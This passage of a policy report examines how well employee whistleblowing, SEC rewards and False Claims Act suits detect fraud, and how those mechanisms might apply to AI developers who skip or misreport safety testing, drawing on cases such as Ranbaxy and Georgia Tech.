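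Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, and *d* the chance that a fraud comes out under normal scrutiny. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is *f* × *d*. Among former Andersen clients, the share caught is *f* if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*. To use invented numbers, if investigators caught three in every 100 companies with other auditors and nine in every 100 former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three.

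"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that one in three corporate frauds is detected (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45), so about two-thirds go undetected. It also estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

One of the estimate's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. The authors checked eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse, and the two groups again looked alike between 2004 and 2006. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as fraudulent as other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching half of all frauds instead of a third.

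The other assumption is that the extra scrutiny found every fraud at former Andersen clients. This is hard to believe, but if it missed some, the normal detection rate is even lower than estimated. If investigators found only 80% of the frauds, the rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their figure for hidden fraud a lower bound.

Another weakness is the choice of events. The best estimate combines 21 frauds that auditors detected with 168 restatements, in which companies corrected their published accounts. The paper excludes clerical errors but acknowledges that restatements are not a measure of fraud. For securities fraud in general, it reports a detection rate of 0.47, which it considers too high because the new auditors had no role in finding some of these frauds. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than between a quarter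 and a half.

Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose only a small share of corporate fraud. If a third of frauds come out, and employees expose 12% of those, they expose roughly 4% of all the frauds that large companies commit. With the higher detection rate of 0.47, the share is still only about 6%. These estimates are rough because the studies used different samples, but the true share would have to be much higher before employees looked like a reliable way to detect fraud.

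### How the leading channel can miss most breaches

Suppose that AI companies commit 300 testing breaches over several years and the authorities learn of 100: 40 from insiders' tips, 25 from audits, 20 from the press and 15 in other ways. Tips account for 40% of the known cases, more than any other channel, but they exposed only 13% of all the breaches. A researcher who could see only the known cases would calculate the same 40% whether 20 or 2,000 breaches were still hidden.

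If a state then begins surprise inspections and finds 100 of the hidden breaches, the share from tips drops from 40% to 20%, although insiders are reporting just as much as before. A high share for tips can therefore mean that insiders report often or that hardly anyone else is looking.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting and gave whistleblowers more protection against dismissal. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of fraud cases exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, and concluded that there was no evidence the protection had worked. But the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, because they too faced new rules and greater legal risks. Excluding the auditors' cases, employees exposed 21 of 107 cases (20%) before the act and five of 29 (17%) after it, a difference that one more employee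 case would have erased. The data therefore give no sign that the protection helped, but there are too few cases to conclude that it didn't.

### How far the comparison holds for AI testing

Fraud usually leaves a trail of payments and accounts, which many people outside the company study for a living. Short sellers, analysts, auditors, shareholders, law firms and the SEC exposed 79 of the 152 frauds that companies did not reveal themselves. A skipped test also leaves some traces, such as an empty log or a missing charge for computing time, but these are on the developer's machines. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and a short seller profits from exposing a missing test only if the news would move the share price.

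If those 79 frauds had stayed hidden and nothing else had changed, employees would have exposed 26 of the remaining 73, or 36% instead of 17%. Without a money trail, employees therefore expose a larger share of the cases that come to light, but fewer than half as many cases come to light in total.

Money also tends to run out, and many of the companies that exposed their own frauds did so when a crisis or a new management team forced them to go through the books. A test that Tarnwick skipped in March won't cause a shortfall in its accounts by December. New managers might find the gap if they asked for the file, but nothing would force them to ask. Again, insiders account for a larger share of a smaller total of detected cases.

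Investors who lose money to fraud sue, and customers and vendors together supplied almost a third of the tips in the ACFE cases. A skipped safety test has no such victims, so tips about it would have to come almost entirely from insiders. Victims also give insiders a reason to act. An employee may find it easier to risk a career for pensioners who are losing their savings than for a danger that the test might not have found.

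Other differences lower the share of cases that insiders would uncover. An evaluator who thinks a biology test was too weak may find that colleagues disagree, whereas an accountant who sees an invented invoice knows that it is wrong. Fear of legal trouble seems to have motivated about a third of the named employees in the fraud study, but AI evaluators may feel less of it because the penalties in the new state laws are aimed at companies. A skipped safety test does not normally cheat the government out of money, so the 14% from industries without qui tam rewards is a better starting point for AI than the 41% from health care.

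Published documents also reduce the share of cases that insiders uncover, at least for late system cards and missing sections, which outsiders can spot on their own. Outsiders have little to read that would show that a company tested the wrong checkpoint, spent only six days on a test or dropped successes from a count. Insiders would probably expose most of the cases of this kind that came to light, and the fraud estimates suggest that many never would.

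## The SEC whistleblower programme

Outside health care, few employees in the fraud studies could expect a reward for speaking up. Congress changed that in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC to pay people whose information leads to a successful case. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

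### From tip to payment

Any individual can file a tip in writing, usually through the SEC's online portal. Insiders, investors, competitors and people who watch the markets can all claim awards, provided their information is original. Original information can come from first-hand knowledge or from an analysis of public material that reveals something not generally known. Of the 47 awards in fiscal 2024 (the year to 30 September 2024), 37 were based on first-hand knowledge, four on analysis and six on both.

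Directors, compliance staff and internal auditors generally can't claim an award for reporting what they learn in those roles. One exception is if they raised the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier. The restriction probably doesn't cover an evaluator who runs tests at Tarnwick, but it might cover the person who checks that Tarnwick follows its own framework.

Tipsters who want both anonymity and an award must file through a lawyer and tell the SEC who they are before it pays them. The law forbids the SEC from revealing a tipster's identity, with some exceptions. When the SEC publishes an award order, it usually blacks out the name of the case and the award percentage.

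The Office of the Whistleblower handles awards, while a separate unit, the Office of Market Intelligence, takes in tips. The SEC (2024) listed that unit's staff as of April 2024 in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, and about 30 of them were lawyers, accountants or market surveillance specialists. The unit processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2023, or about five per working day for each of these 30 people. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 in fiscal 2025, which would mean about seven a day each for the same staff.

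A promising tip can lead the SEC to open an investigation, widen an existing one or send examiners to a firm. Investigators may then go back to the tipster many times for help with documents and witnesses. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower office posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks they contributed has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff take statements from the investigators and recommend an award percentage. The claimant can contest the preliminary decision, and the commissioners have 30 days to call for a further review. A claimant who loses can appeal to a federal court.

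The SEC's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give no average time from tip to payment. Investigations commonly take about two years to reach charges, and the award process can add several more. In fiscal 2025 the fund that pays the awards paid whistleblowers about $170 million, although the SEC approved only about $60 million in new awards that year, which also suggests a lag. If a Tarnwick evaluator filed a tip today and everything went well, the money might arrive in 2030 or later.

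### How the SEC sets an award

The total award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC actually collects, and everyone who helped shares it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time. The whistleblower won an award but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected anything.

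If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million, the SEC presumes that the tipster should get the full 30%. It applied this presumption about 90% of the time in fiscal 2024. The presumption does not apply if the tipster took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with the company's internal reporting system.

Suppose the SEC orders an investment firm to pay $20 million and collects $12 million of it. Only one person tipped off the SEC, and she did so promptly. Thirty per cent of $12 million is $3.6 million, which is under the $5 million limit, so she would normally receive the full $3.6 million. If she had instead known about the fraud for three years before reporting it, the SEC would have to choose a percentage. At 15%, she would receive $1.8 million.

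For larger cases, the SEC weighs how significant the information was, how much the tipster helped and how much the SEC needed the case. It can also pay more to someone who used the company's internal reporting system, though this isn't required. An early tip can earn much more than a later one. In 2024 the SEC awarded about $82 million to a person whose tip had started the investigations in one case, and about $16 million to a second person who came later and helped with one aspect of it.

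In fiscal 2025, eight people lost part of their awards because they delayed reporting, up from three the year before. A tipster who goes to the press first can lose the whole award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but didn't tell the SEC until its investigation was well under way. In September 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that the SEC owed him nothing. Most of the AI insiders whose stories are public also went to journalists, so under these rules they would have risked losing any award.

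### The numbers, and what they leave out

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From two prolific filers | From everyone else | Award recipients | Money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | 68 | Nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | More than 14,000 | About 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

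The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). A few very large awards can make up much of a year's total. In 2023, a single tipster received $279 million, nearly half of that year's money. In 2026, one award of nearly $20 million, for a tip about securities manipulation, made up about an eighth of the total (WFTV, *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case*, 2026).

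Dividing 47 recipients by 24,980 tips gives 0.2%, but this is not the success rate of tips, because the people who received awards in 2024 had mostly filed theirs years earlier. A tip can also be accurate and useful without earning an award, if the sanctions are too small to qualify ($900,000, for example) or if the tipster never applies. And one case can have many recipients, such as the seven people who shared $28 million in fiscal 2024. To calculate a success rate, the SEC would have to follow all the tips from one year until it had closed every resulting inquiry, and publish the outcomes.

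The two prolific filers, who sent roughly 33,000 tips in three years, make the calculation even less meaningful. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* points out that they accounted for essentially all of the apparent surge in 2024. Without them, the number of tips was flat in 2024 and then rose by more than a third in 2025. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025, but it can't use this power against someone who sends thousands of useless tips and never applies for an award.

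About 62% of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, or roughly 29, were insiders. Twenty-seven of the 47 prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, while the other 20 contributed to one that was already open. If insiders made up the same share of the 27, about 17 insiders brought the SEC a new case. This is a small number for a programme of that size, although it excludes anyone whose tip was useful but earned no award.

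In the SEC's reports for 2020 and 2021, around three-quarters or more of the insiders who received awards had first complained inside their companies. The 2024 and 2025 reports do not give this share. One recipient in 2024, who was awarded more than $37 million, had complained internally so persistently that the employer investigated, found misconduct and reported itself to the SEC. Large rewards evidently don't stop everyone from going to their managers first, though these figures leave out people who complained internally and got a satisfactory answer.

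### Fewer staff and fewer cases

The SEC cut its headcount by 17% in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), and its enforcement priorities changed under the new administration. Cases have fallen sharply since Paul Atkins became chairman in 2025. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions and orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. The number of actions was 22% lower than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

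In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought 583 actions and won orders for a record $8.2 billion, according to Whistleblower Network News, a news site that supports whistleblowers. More than half of that money came from a single judgment against Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company, so the fall since then is less dramatic than it looks. It still matters to tipsters, because they can't earn an award unless the SEC brings a case, and a decline in cases now will probably mean fewer awards in a few years.

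SEC leaders argue that case counts and dollar totals are a poor measure of their work. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) adds that they see the past year as a starting point and are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities. These include market manipulation, insider trading and frauds against ordinary investors, for which the SEC set up a special working group in 2026. They also include misleading corporate disclosures, the category that a false statement about AI testing would have to fit.

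The drop in awards alarmed advocates. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The same site's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warns that continued denials will discourage people from coming forward. The tip counts don't show this so far, since tips from people other than the two prolific filers rose in the year that awards collapsed. But potential tipsters may take time to notice that the SEC has become less generous.

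Sean McKessy, the first head of the whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, was less worried and saw "reason for cautious optimism" in Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). SEC staff had recommended 82 awards during fiscal 2025, but the commissioners made 48. The increase to 65 in 2026 suggests that some of the other recommendations became awards that year. Smoak, whose firm also represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme.

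### Protection from retaliation

Two federal laws protect people who report securities violations, and an employee could easily miss the differences between them. Under Dodd-Frank, someone who suffers retaliation can sue the employer directly in federal court and win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers reinstatement, ordinary back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. It mainly covers staff and contractors of companies with publicly registered securities, and they must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

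In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An employee who reports to the company first, as most award recipients did, therefore has no Dodd-Frank protection until they also report to the SEC.

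The employee can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is public. *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) settled what the employee has to prove. Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS fired him in 2012. An evaluator whose manager wants a lower score for a dangerous capability is in much the same position, although no SEC rule requires evaluators to certify their findings.

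A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court disagreed, again unanimously. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee without the report. This standard is fairly generous to employees, but the appeals court threw out the verdict again in February 2025, this time over the wording of the jury instructions, which left Murray without a final award thirteen years after he lost his job.

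The SEC can itself punish retaliation against whistleblowers, but it had brought only five such cases by September 2024. It has acted much more often against agreements that discourage people from reporting. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC had brought 32 cases under this rule by the same date, 11 of them in fiscal 2024.

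In the largest case, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million. It had made hundreds of clients sign settlements that allowed them to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact it on their own initiative. GQG Partners, an investment adviser, paid $500,000 after it had 12 job candidates sign confidentiality agreements that barred them from volunteering information to the government. It had also made a former employee declare that they had not reported any violations. Seven public companies together paid more than $3 million for offences that included making employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

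The SEC does not describe any need to prove that an agreement silenced a particular tipster. This makes the rule easier to enforce than a ban on retaliation, because the evidence is a document the company wrote. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the agreements OpenAI used. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An agreement that stopped an evaluator from telling California's Attorney General about a skipped test would violate the rule only if it also obstructed reports to the SEC.

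### Evidence that tips and rewards work

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched government records of employees' allegations with American enforcement actions for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. It compared the outcomes of cases with and without a whistleblower, allowing for differences in the companies and the offences.

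In cases with a whistleblower, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for companies and more than $50 million higher for the employees involved. Guilty executives received prison sentences about two years longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner. Some of this difference may arise because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds, and the researchers could adjust only for the kinds of severity they could measure. The study is still good evidence that insiders help investigators. But nearly all of its cases predate the SEC's first award in 2012, so it provides little evidence about whether paying insiders leads more of them to come forward.

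Berger and Lee (2022) address that question more directly in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some companies already faced a similar threat before 2010, because state pension funds held their shares and state law rewarded whistleblowers who exposed fraud against the state. The new federal rewards should therefore have affected these companies little and others more. Berger and Lee compared changes in the two groups after Dodd–Frank and estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by about 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to this threat, relative to the others.

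This is the stronger design for judging the effect of rewards, because a general change in the economy or in accounting rules should have affected both groups. It would mislead if something else around 2010 affected them differently, and many new financial rules were introduced around then. The result also depends on how well the researchers' measures track fraud, since nobody can observe all of it. If the estimate is about right, the programme does more good than its small number of award recipients suggests, because fraud that managers decide not to commit produces no tips.

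### Delays, useless tips and the role of lawyers

Critics complain about the programme's backlog, and the SEC's own figures support them. In fiscal 2024 the whistleblower office received 396 award applications and 49 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, but the SEC issued only 163 final orders. The office had 18 lawyers below management level. In 2022 the SEC's inspector general made eight recommendations for running the programme better, and the SEC told Grassley that it had done enough for the inspector general to close all of them. It also had a new system for tracking claims.

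The SEC then processed many more claims in fiscal 2025, when it gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. A shortened procedure for straightforward denials helped. This may explain some of the fall in the share of successful claims, from 36% between October 2020 and April 2024 to about 15% in 2025, because denying the weakest claims first temporarily lowers the success rate. The SEC may also have become stricter, but outsiders can't easily tell because it redacts so much from its orders.

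Useless tips take up the intake unit's time, but the two prolific filers are probably a smaller burden than their number of tips suggests, because staff can learn to recognise their submissions. The other 15,000 tips need more attention. In fiscal 2025 only 11% of all whistleblower tips concerned corporate disclosures and accounts, by the tipsters' own classification, while 55% concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers. A tip about a misleading AI safety statement would therefore join a queue made up mostly of tips on other subjects, and the person who opened it would probably know more about financial markets than about AI development.

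Lawyers screen out some tips before they reach the SEC. They usually work for a share of the award, so they have good reason to turn away hopeless clients. Platt (2023), in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, argues that this hands a public function to private firms that face little scrutiny, and that a few well-connected firms have benefited especially. Such critics worry about career moves like McKessy's, from the SEC to a whistleblower firm. The firms can reply that experienced lawyers choose and present cases better, which would concentrate awards even if the SEC treated all firms equally. Neither side can prove its case because there is no public data on the tips that each firm filed and lost.

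Paying lawyers this way also leaves whistleblowers with small cases unrepresented. If sanctions barely pass the threshold, at $1.1 million, the largest possible award is $330,000. A lawyer who takes a third would earn at most $110,000 for several years' work, with a high chance of earning nothing.

### False statements about AI testing

A company that skips a safety test breaks securities law only if it misleads investors about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also requires intent or recklessness, although the SEC can bring some cases over careless statements made in selling securities. These rules also apply to private companies when they sell shares to investors or employees.

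Tips about misleading safety claims can qualify for an award. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. A tip that led to that case could have earned an award of $20 million to $60 million. But Boeing's investors had already seen two planes crash and the rest of the fleet grounded, so safety clearly affected the value of their shares.

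The case against Tarnwick would be harder to make. Suppose it tells investors that its new model stayed below the company's cyberattack threshold, when the logs show that the model exceeded it. If the true result would have delayed a product that investors were counting on, the statement could well be securities fraud. If Tarnwick says only that it "takes safety seriously", a court would probably dismiss this as too vague to mislead anyone. Weak elicitation falls between these two cases. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A statement that "we believe the model poses little biological risk" might therefore be misleading if the model refused to take the only test.

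Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have filed reports with the SEC for many years. The securities filings that other AI developers made in 2026 create more scope for tips to the SEC, because a company that offers shares to the public has to describe its business and risks in formal documents. Investors who buy in a registered offering can sue over a false statement in those documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. A company also risks liability if it says a problem "could" happen when it already has. Employees gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection once the company's shares are registered or it has to file regular reports, but not when it has only filed a draft.

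Insiders could then compare what a developer tells its investors with its test logs. Companies will usually try to limit what can be compared, and their lawyers tend to prefer broad warnings that are rarely false, such as that testing may fail to find every dangerous capability. The cases may also be too small to earn a reward. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI, but the penalties totalled $400,000, well under the $1 million threshold. A civil penalty under California's SB 53 would not make up the difference, because the SEC counts a state attorney general's case as a related action only if it is criminal.

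## Qui tam suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. It lets an insider file the case, known as a qui tam suit, while an insider who tips off the SEC has to wait for the agency to bring one. Qui tam suits brought in more than three-quarters of the money the government won under the Act in fiscal 2025, and some have been about faked or missing tests.

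### From false claim to payment

The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly uses a false statement material to such a claim. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), filed against the Georgia Institute of Technology, quotes the definitions. A claim is any request for payment, including one sent to a contractor that is spending federal money on the government's behalf. A statement is material if it naturally tends to influence payment. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge, so the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud.

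The relator files the suit in a federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the defendant can see it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The department then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join. Judges often extend this period, sometimes by years. If the department joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, as Judge Willett explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026). The department can still join later if it has good cause, and can ask the court to dismiss the suit even if the relator objects.

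A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2024 was between $13,946 and $27,894. The relator receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department joined the suit and 25% to 30% if it didn't. Several tipsters can share an SEC award, but under the False Claims Act only the first relator to file can normally pursue a given fraud. If the facts are already in the news, a relator usually needs independent knowledge of them, which most insiders have.

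Suppose a federal agency pays Tarnwick $10 million, in 20 invoices, under a contract that requires four weeks of cyberattack testing. Tarnwick stops after six days and certifies that it did all four weeks. If a court decides that the agency lost the full $10 million, Tarnwick owes $30 million in damages and between about $280,000 and $560,000 in penalties. Leaving the penalties aside, an evaluator who brought the suit would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the department joined the suit, or $7.5 million to $9 million if she won without it. In practice, Tarnwick would argue that the agency got a working model and lost much less than $10 million, and the two sides would probably settle.

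### Which suits survive

Filing a qui tam suit is much harder than filling in the SEC's online form. Courts generally don't let relators represent themselves, and a fraud complaint has to specify who did what and when. As with SEC tips, the lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and screen out weak cases.

Suppose a successful suit would recover $10 million, the relator would get 20% of it, and the lawyer would take 40% of that, or $800,000. With a 90% chance of winning, the case is worth $720,000 to the lawyer on average. With a 5% chance, it is worth $40,000, which wouldn't pay for many weeks of work, so the lawyer will turn it down. A relator with a small but well-documented case has a better chance of finding a lawyer than a whistleblower with a similar case at the SEC, because a losing defendant must also pay the relator's reasonable legal costs.

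The Justice Department's decision whether to join a suit is a second filter. The department has historically joined between a fifth and a quarter of suits, and many relators drop their cases when it declines, since they would have to pay for the rest of the investigation and perhaps a trial. The suits it joins usually account for about nine-tenths of the money from qui tam cases in a year. Because the department picks the strong cases, this doesn't prove that its help wins cases.

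The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest annual figures. Relators filed a record 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, more than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits. More than $5.7 billion concerned health care, where employees exposed an unusually large share of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Everything else, including defence contracts and customs duties, made up about a sixth of the total.

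The department's announcement says that it and the relators who proceeded alone both won significant sums, but doesn't divide the $5.3 billion between them. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the annual figure includes a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, even though the verdict is under appeal and has not yet produced any money. Relators won that verdict in a suit the department declined to join, and it accounts for about 30% of the year's qui tam total. Relators received less money despite the record recoveries, according to The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

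### Ranbaxy's drug tests

Ranbaxy, then India's largest maker of generic drugs, sold many of them in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on the manufacturer's own test data when deciding whether to approve a generic drug, much as readers of a system card rely on the developer.

The Ranbaxy case began with an outside inspection. South Africa was buying the company's AIDS medicine, and an inspector working on its behalf discovered fraud at Vimta Labs, a contractor that had run clinical tests of the medicine, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) recounts that in August 2004 Rajinder Kumar gave a World Health Organization report on Vimta to Dinesh Thakur, who worked under him managing Ranbaxy's research information.

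Thakur's job was to find out how far the problem went. Ranbaxy had separate groups for different regions, which almost never shared information, so nobody knew how the company had won all its approvals. An extract from Eban's book, published in ThePrint, describes how Thakur had his team check the company's data against its submissions around the world. The team found that scientists had substituted cheaper ingredients and manipulated test settings. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports that they had also bought brand-name drugs and tested those in place of Ranbaxy's own. In a slide presentation in late 2004, Kumar told a board committee that Ranbaxy had lied to regulators and falsified data for more than 200 products.

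Most insiders know about one part of a fraud, but Thakur knew about nearly all of Ranbaxy's because his boss had told him to investigate. He could describe to the authorities both his team's findings and what the directors had learned from Kumar's slides. He left Ranbaxy in 2005 after the managers failed to correct the problems, reported them to the US authorities that year and filed his qui tam suit in 2007. According to his lawyers at Stein Mitchell (2013), the suit alleged that Ranbaxy had backdated some tests and submitted data for others it had never run.

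The authorities acted before the suit ended. They searched Ranbaxy's American offices in 2007, and the FDA banned about 30 of the company's drugs in 2008. In 2009 the agency accused Ranbaxy of falsifying data and stopped reviewing drugs made at one of the company's Indian plants. But the false claims covered by the eventual settlement continued until September 2010, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. That was five years after Thakur first went to the authorities.

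In May 2013, eight years after Thakur's first report, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges and the company agreed to pay $500 million (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013) divides the sum into $150 million in criminal penalties, $231.8 million in federal civil recoveries and $118.2 million for the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal civil recoveries. His lawyers said he would also get 21% of what participating states recovered, so his total was presumably higher.

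### Georgia Tech's security score

The Defense Department requires contractors that handle its sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. When the Georgia Tech case began, contractors reported their own compliance scores to the department, and no outside body checked them. The Georgia Tech case is closer to AI testing than the Ranbaxy case, because the tested product was a computer system and its developer also graded it.

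At Georgia Tech, Christopher Craig managed the cybersecurity staff and Kyle Koza was the principal security engineer. Their complaint, *US ex rel Craig v. Georgia Tech Research Corp* (2022, Phillips & Cohen copy), starts with a routine request in November 2021 for Koza to open some servers to the internet. The servers belonged to the Astrolavos Lab, which did cybersecurity research for the Defense Department, and Koza noticed that they lacked the required anti-malware software. The lab's system administrator replied that the professor in charge didn't want it and that the lab had an exemption, but Koza checked and found that it had none.

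A Georgia Tech contracts official warned that the university was "at risk for a false claim", and her office stopped billing for the lab's work. According to Koza, the chief information security officer then told the office that the problems were fixed, although several remained, and ordered the security staff not to contact the office directly. The office then resumed billing.

The two men had a thorough written record, including emails with the lab and the contracts office, the lab's security plan and the compliance report on it. Koza filed an internal ethics report in December 2021, gave emails and screenshots of messages to the investigator, and updated the report until April 2022. By then Craig had received a poor performance review, which both men considered retaliation. Koza resigned in June, saying that Georgia Tech had forced him out, and they sued on 8 July.

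Some of their allegations were about the wording of rules. One rule required systems to "terminate (automatically)" a user's session when a set condition was met. Several labs let users end their sessions by hand, and the compliance team accepted this because it thought the brackets made automation optional. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about how a company interpreted its obligations, but that company had written them itself, unlike a Defense Department contractor, which has to interpret someone else's standard.

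The Justice Department joined the suit in February 2024, nineteen months after it was filed. Skadden's *DOJ Enters First Intervention in Cybersecurity Qui Tam* (2024) identifies this as the first time the department had joined a qui tam suit about cybersecurity. In August the department filed a 99-page complaint with an allegation that Craig and Koza had not made in their 32-page complaint. As the department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud* summarises the allegation, Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "campus-wide" computer system that did not exist. Georgia Tech had never calculated a score for the lab.

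Former employees described the system behind the score as "fictitious", and a senior official had warned that reporting the score would be misleading. Craig and Koza had reported missing software and a lax compliance process. Investigators, who could question other former staff, found a false score in a federal database, which was easier to prove and more closely tied to payment than the problems the two had reported. An evaluator at Tarnwick who knew only that a test had been weak might similarly lead an authority to a false figure she had never seen.

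Georgia Tech's research corporation settled in September 2025 for $875,000 and denied the allegations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports that the university said the government had mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* specifies that half of the payment was restitution, so the corporation paid twice the restitution amount rather than three times. The relators received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement, and kept the right to claim their legal costs. An equal split would give each of them about $100,000, a little over three years after they sued.

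Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) calls the amount surprisingly small. It equals about 0.2% of the value of the government contracts that the corporation signed in 2022 alone. The relators mentioned no breach of the lab's data in their complaint, and Craig had told colleagues that he knew of no security incident there. If an AI developer skipped a safety test and no harm followed, the government would have the same difficulty putting a price on the risk.

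### A suit that the government ended

Brook Jackson's case shows that the government may not want a relator's help. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson as a regional director. She worked there for about two weeks and repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the FDA.

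Jackson sued in January 2021 and later alleged that Pfizer's submissions to the FDA contained fabricated or manipulated data. The Justice Department initially declined to join the suit. After she amended her complaint, the department joined in order to have the suit dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with years of litigation. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. The suit ended without a trial, and the department may well have been right that her allegations were weak.

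The case is worrying for AI because the government was also the customer, having agreed to buy 100 million doses. An agency that has built its work around a developer's model might likewise prefer not to hear in court that the model's tests were false, and the Justice Department could end the suit for reasons that have little to do with the tests.

Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The Act protects employees who try to stop false claims, and the trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she was doing so or that Ventavia knew it. The appeals court agreed that her claim failed. An evaluator who complains that a test was unsafe, without mentioning the government's money, could face the same problem.

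### Whether rewards bring better suits

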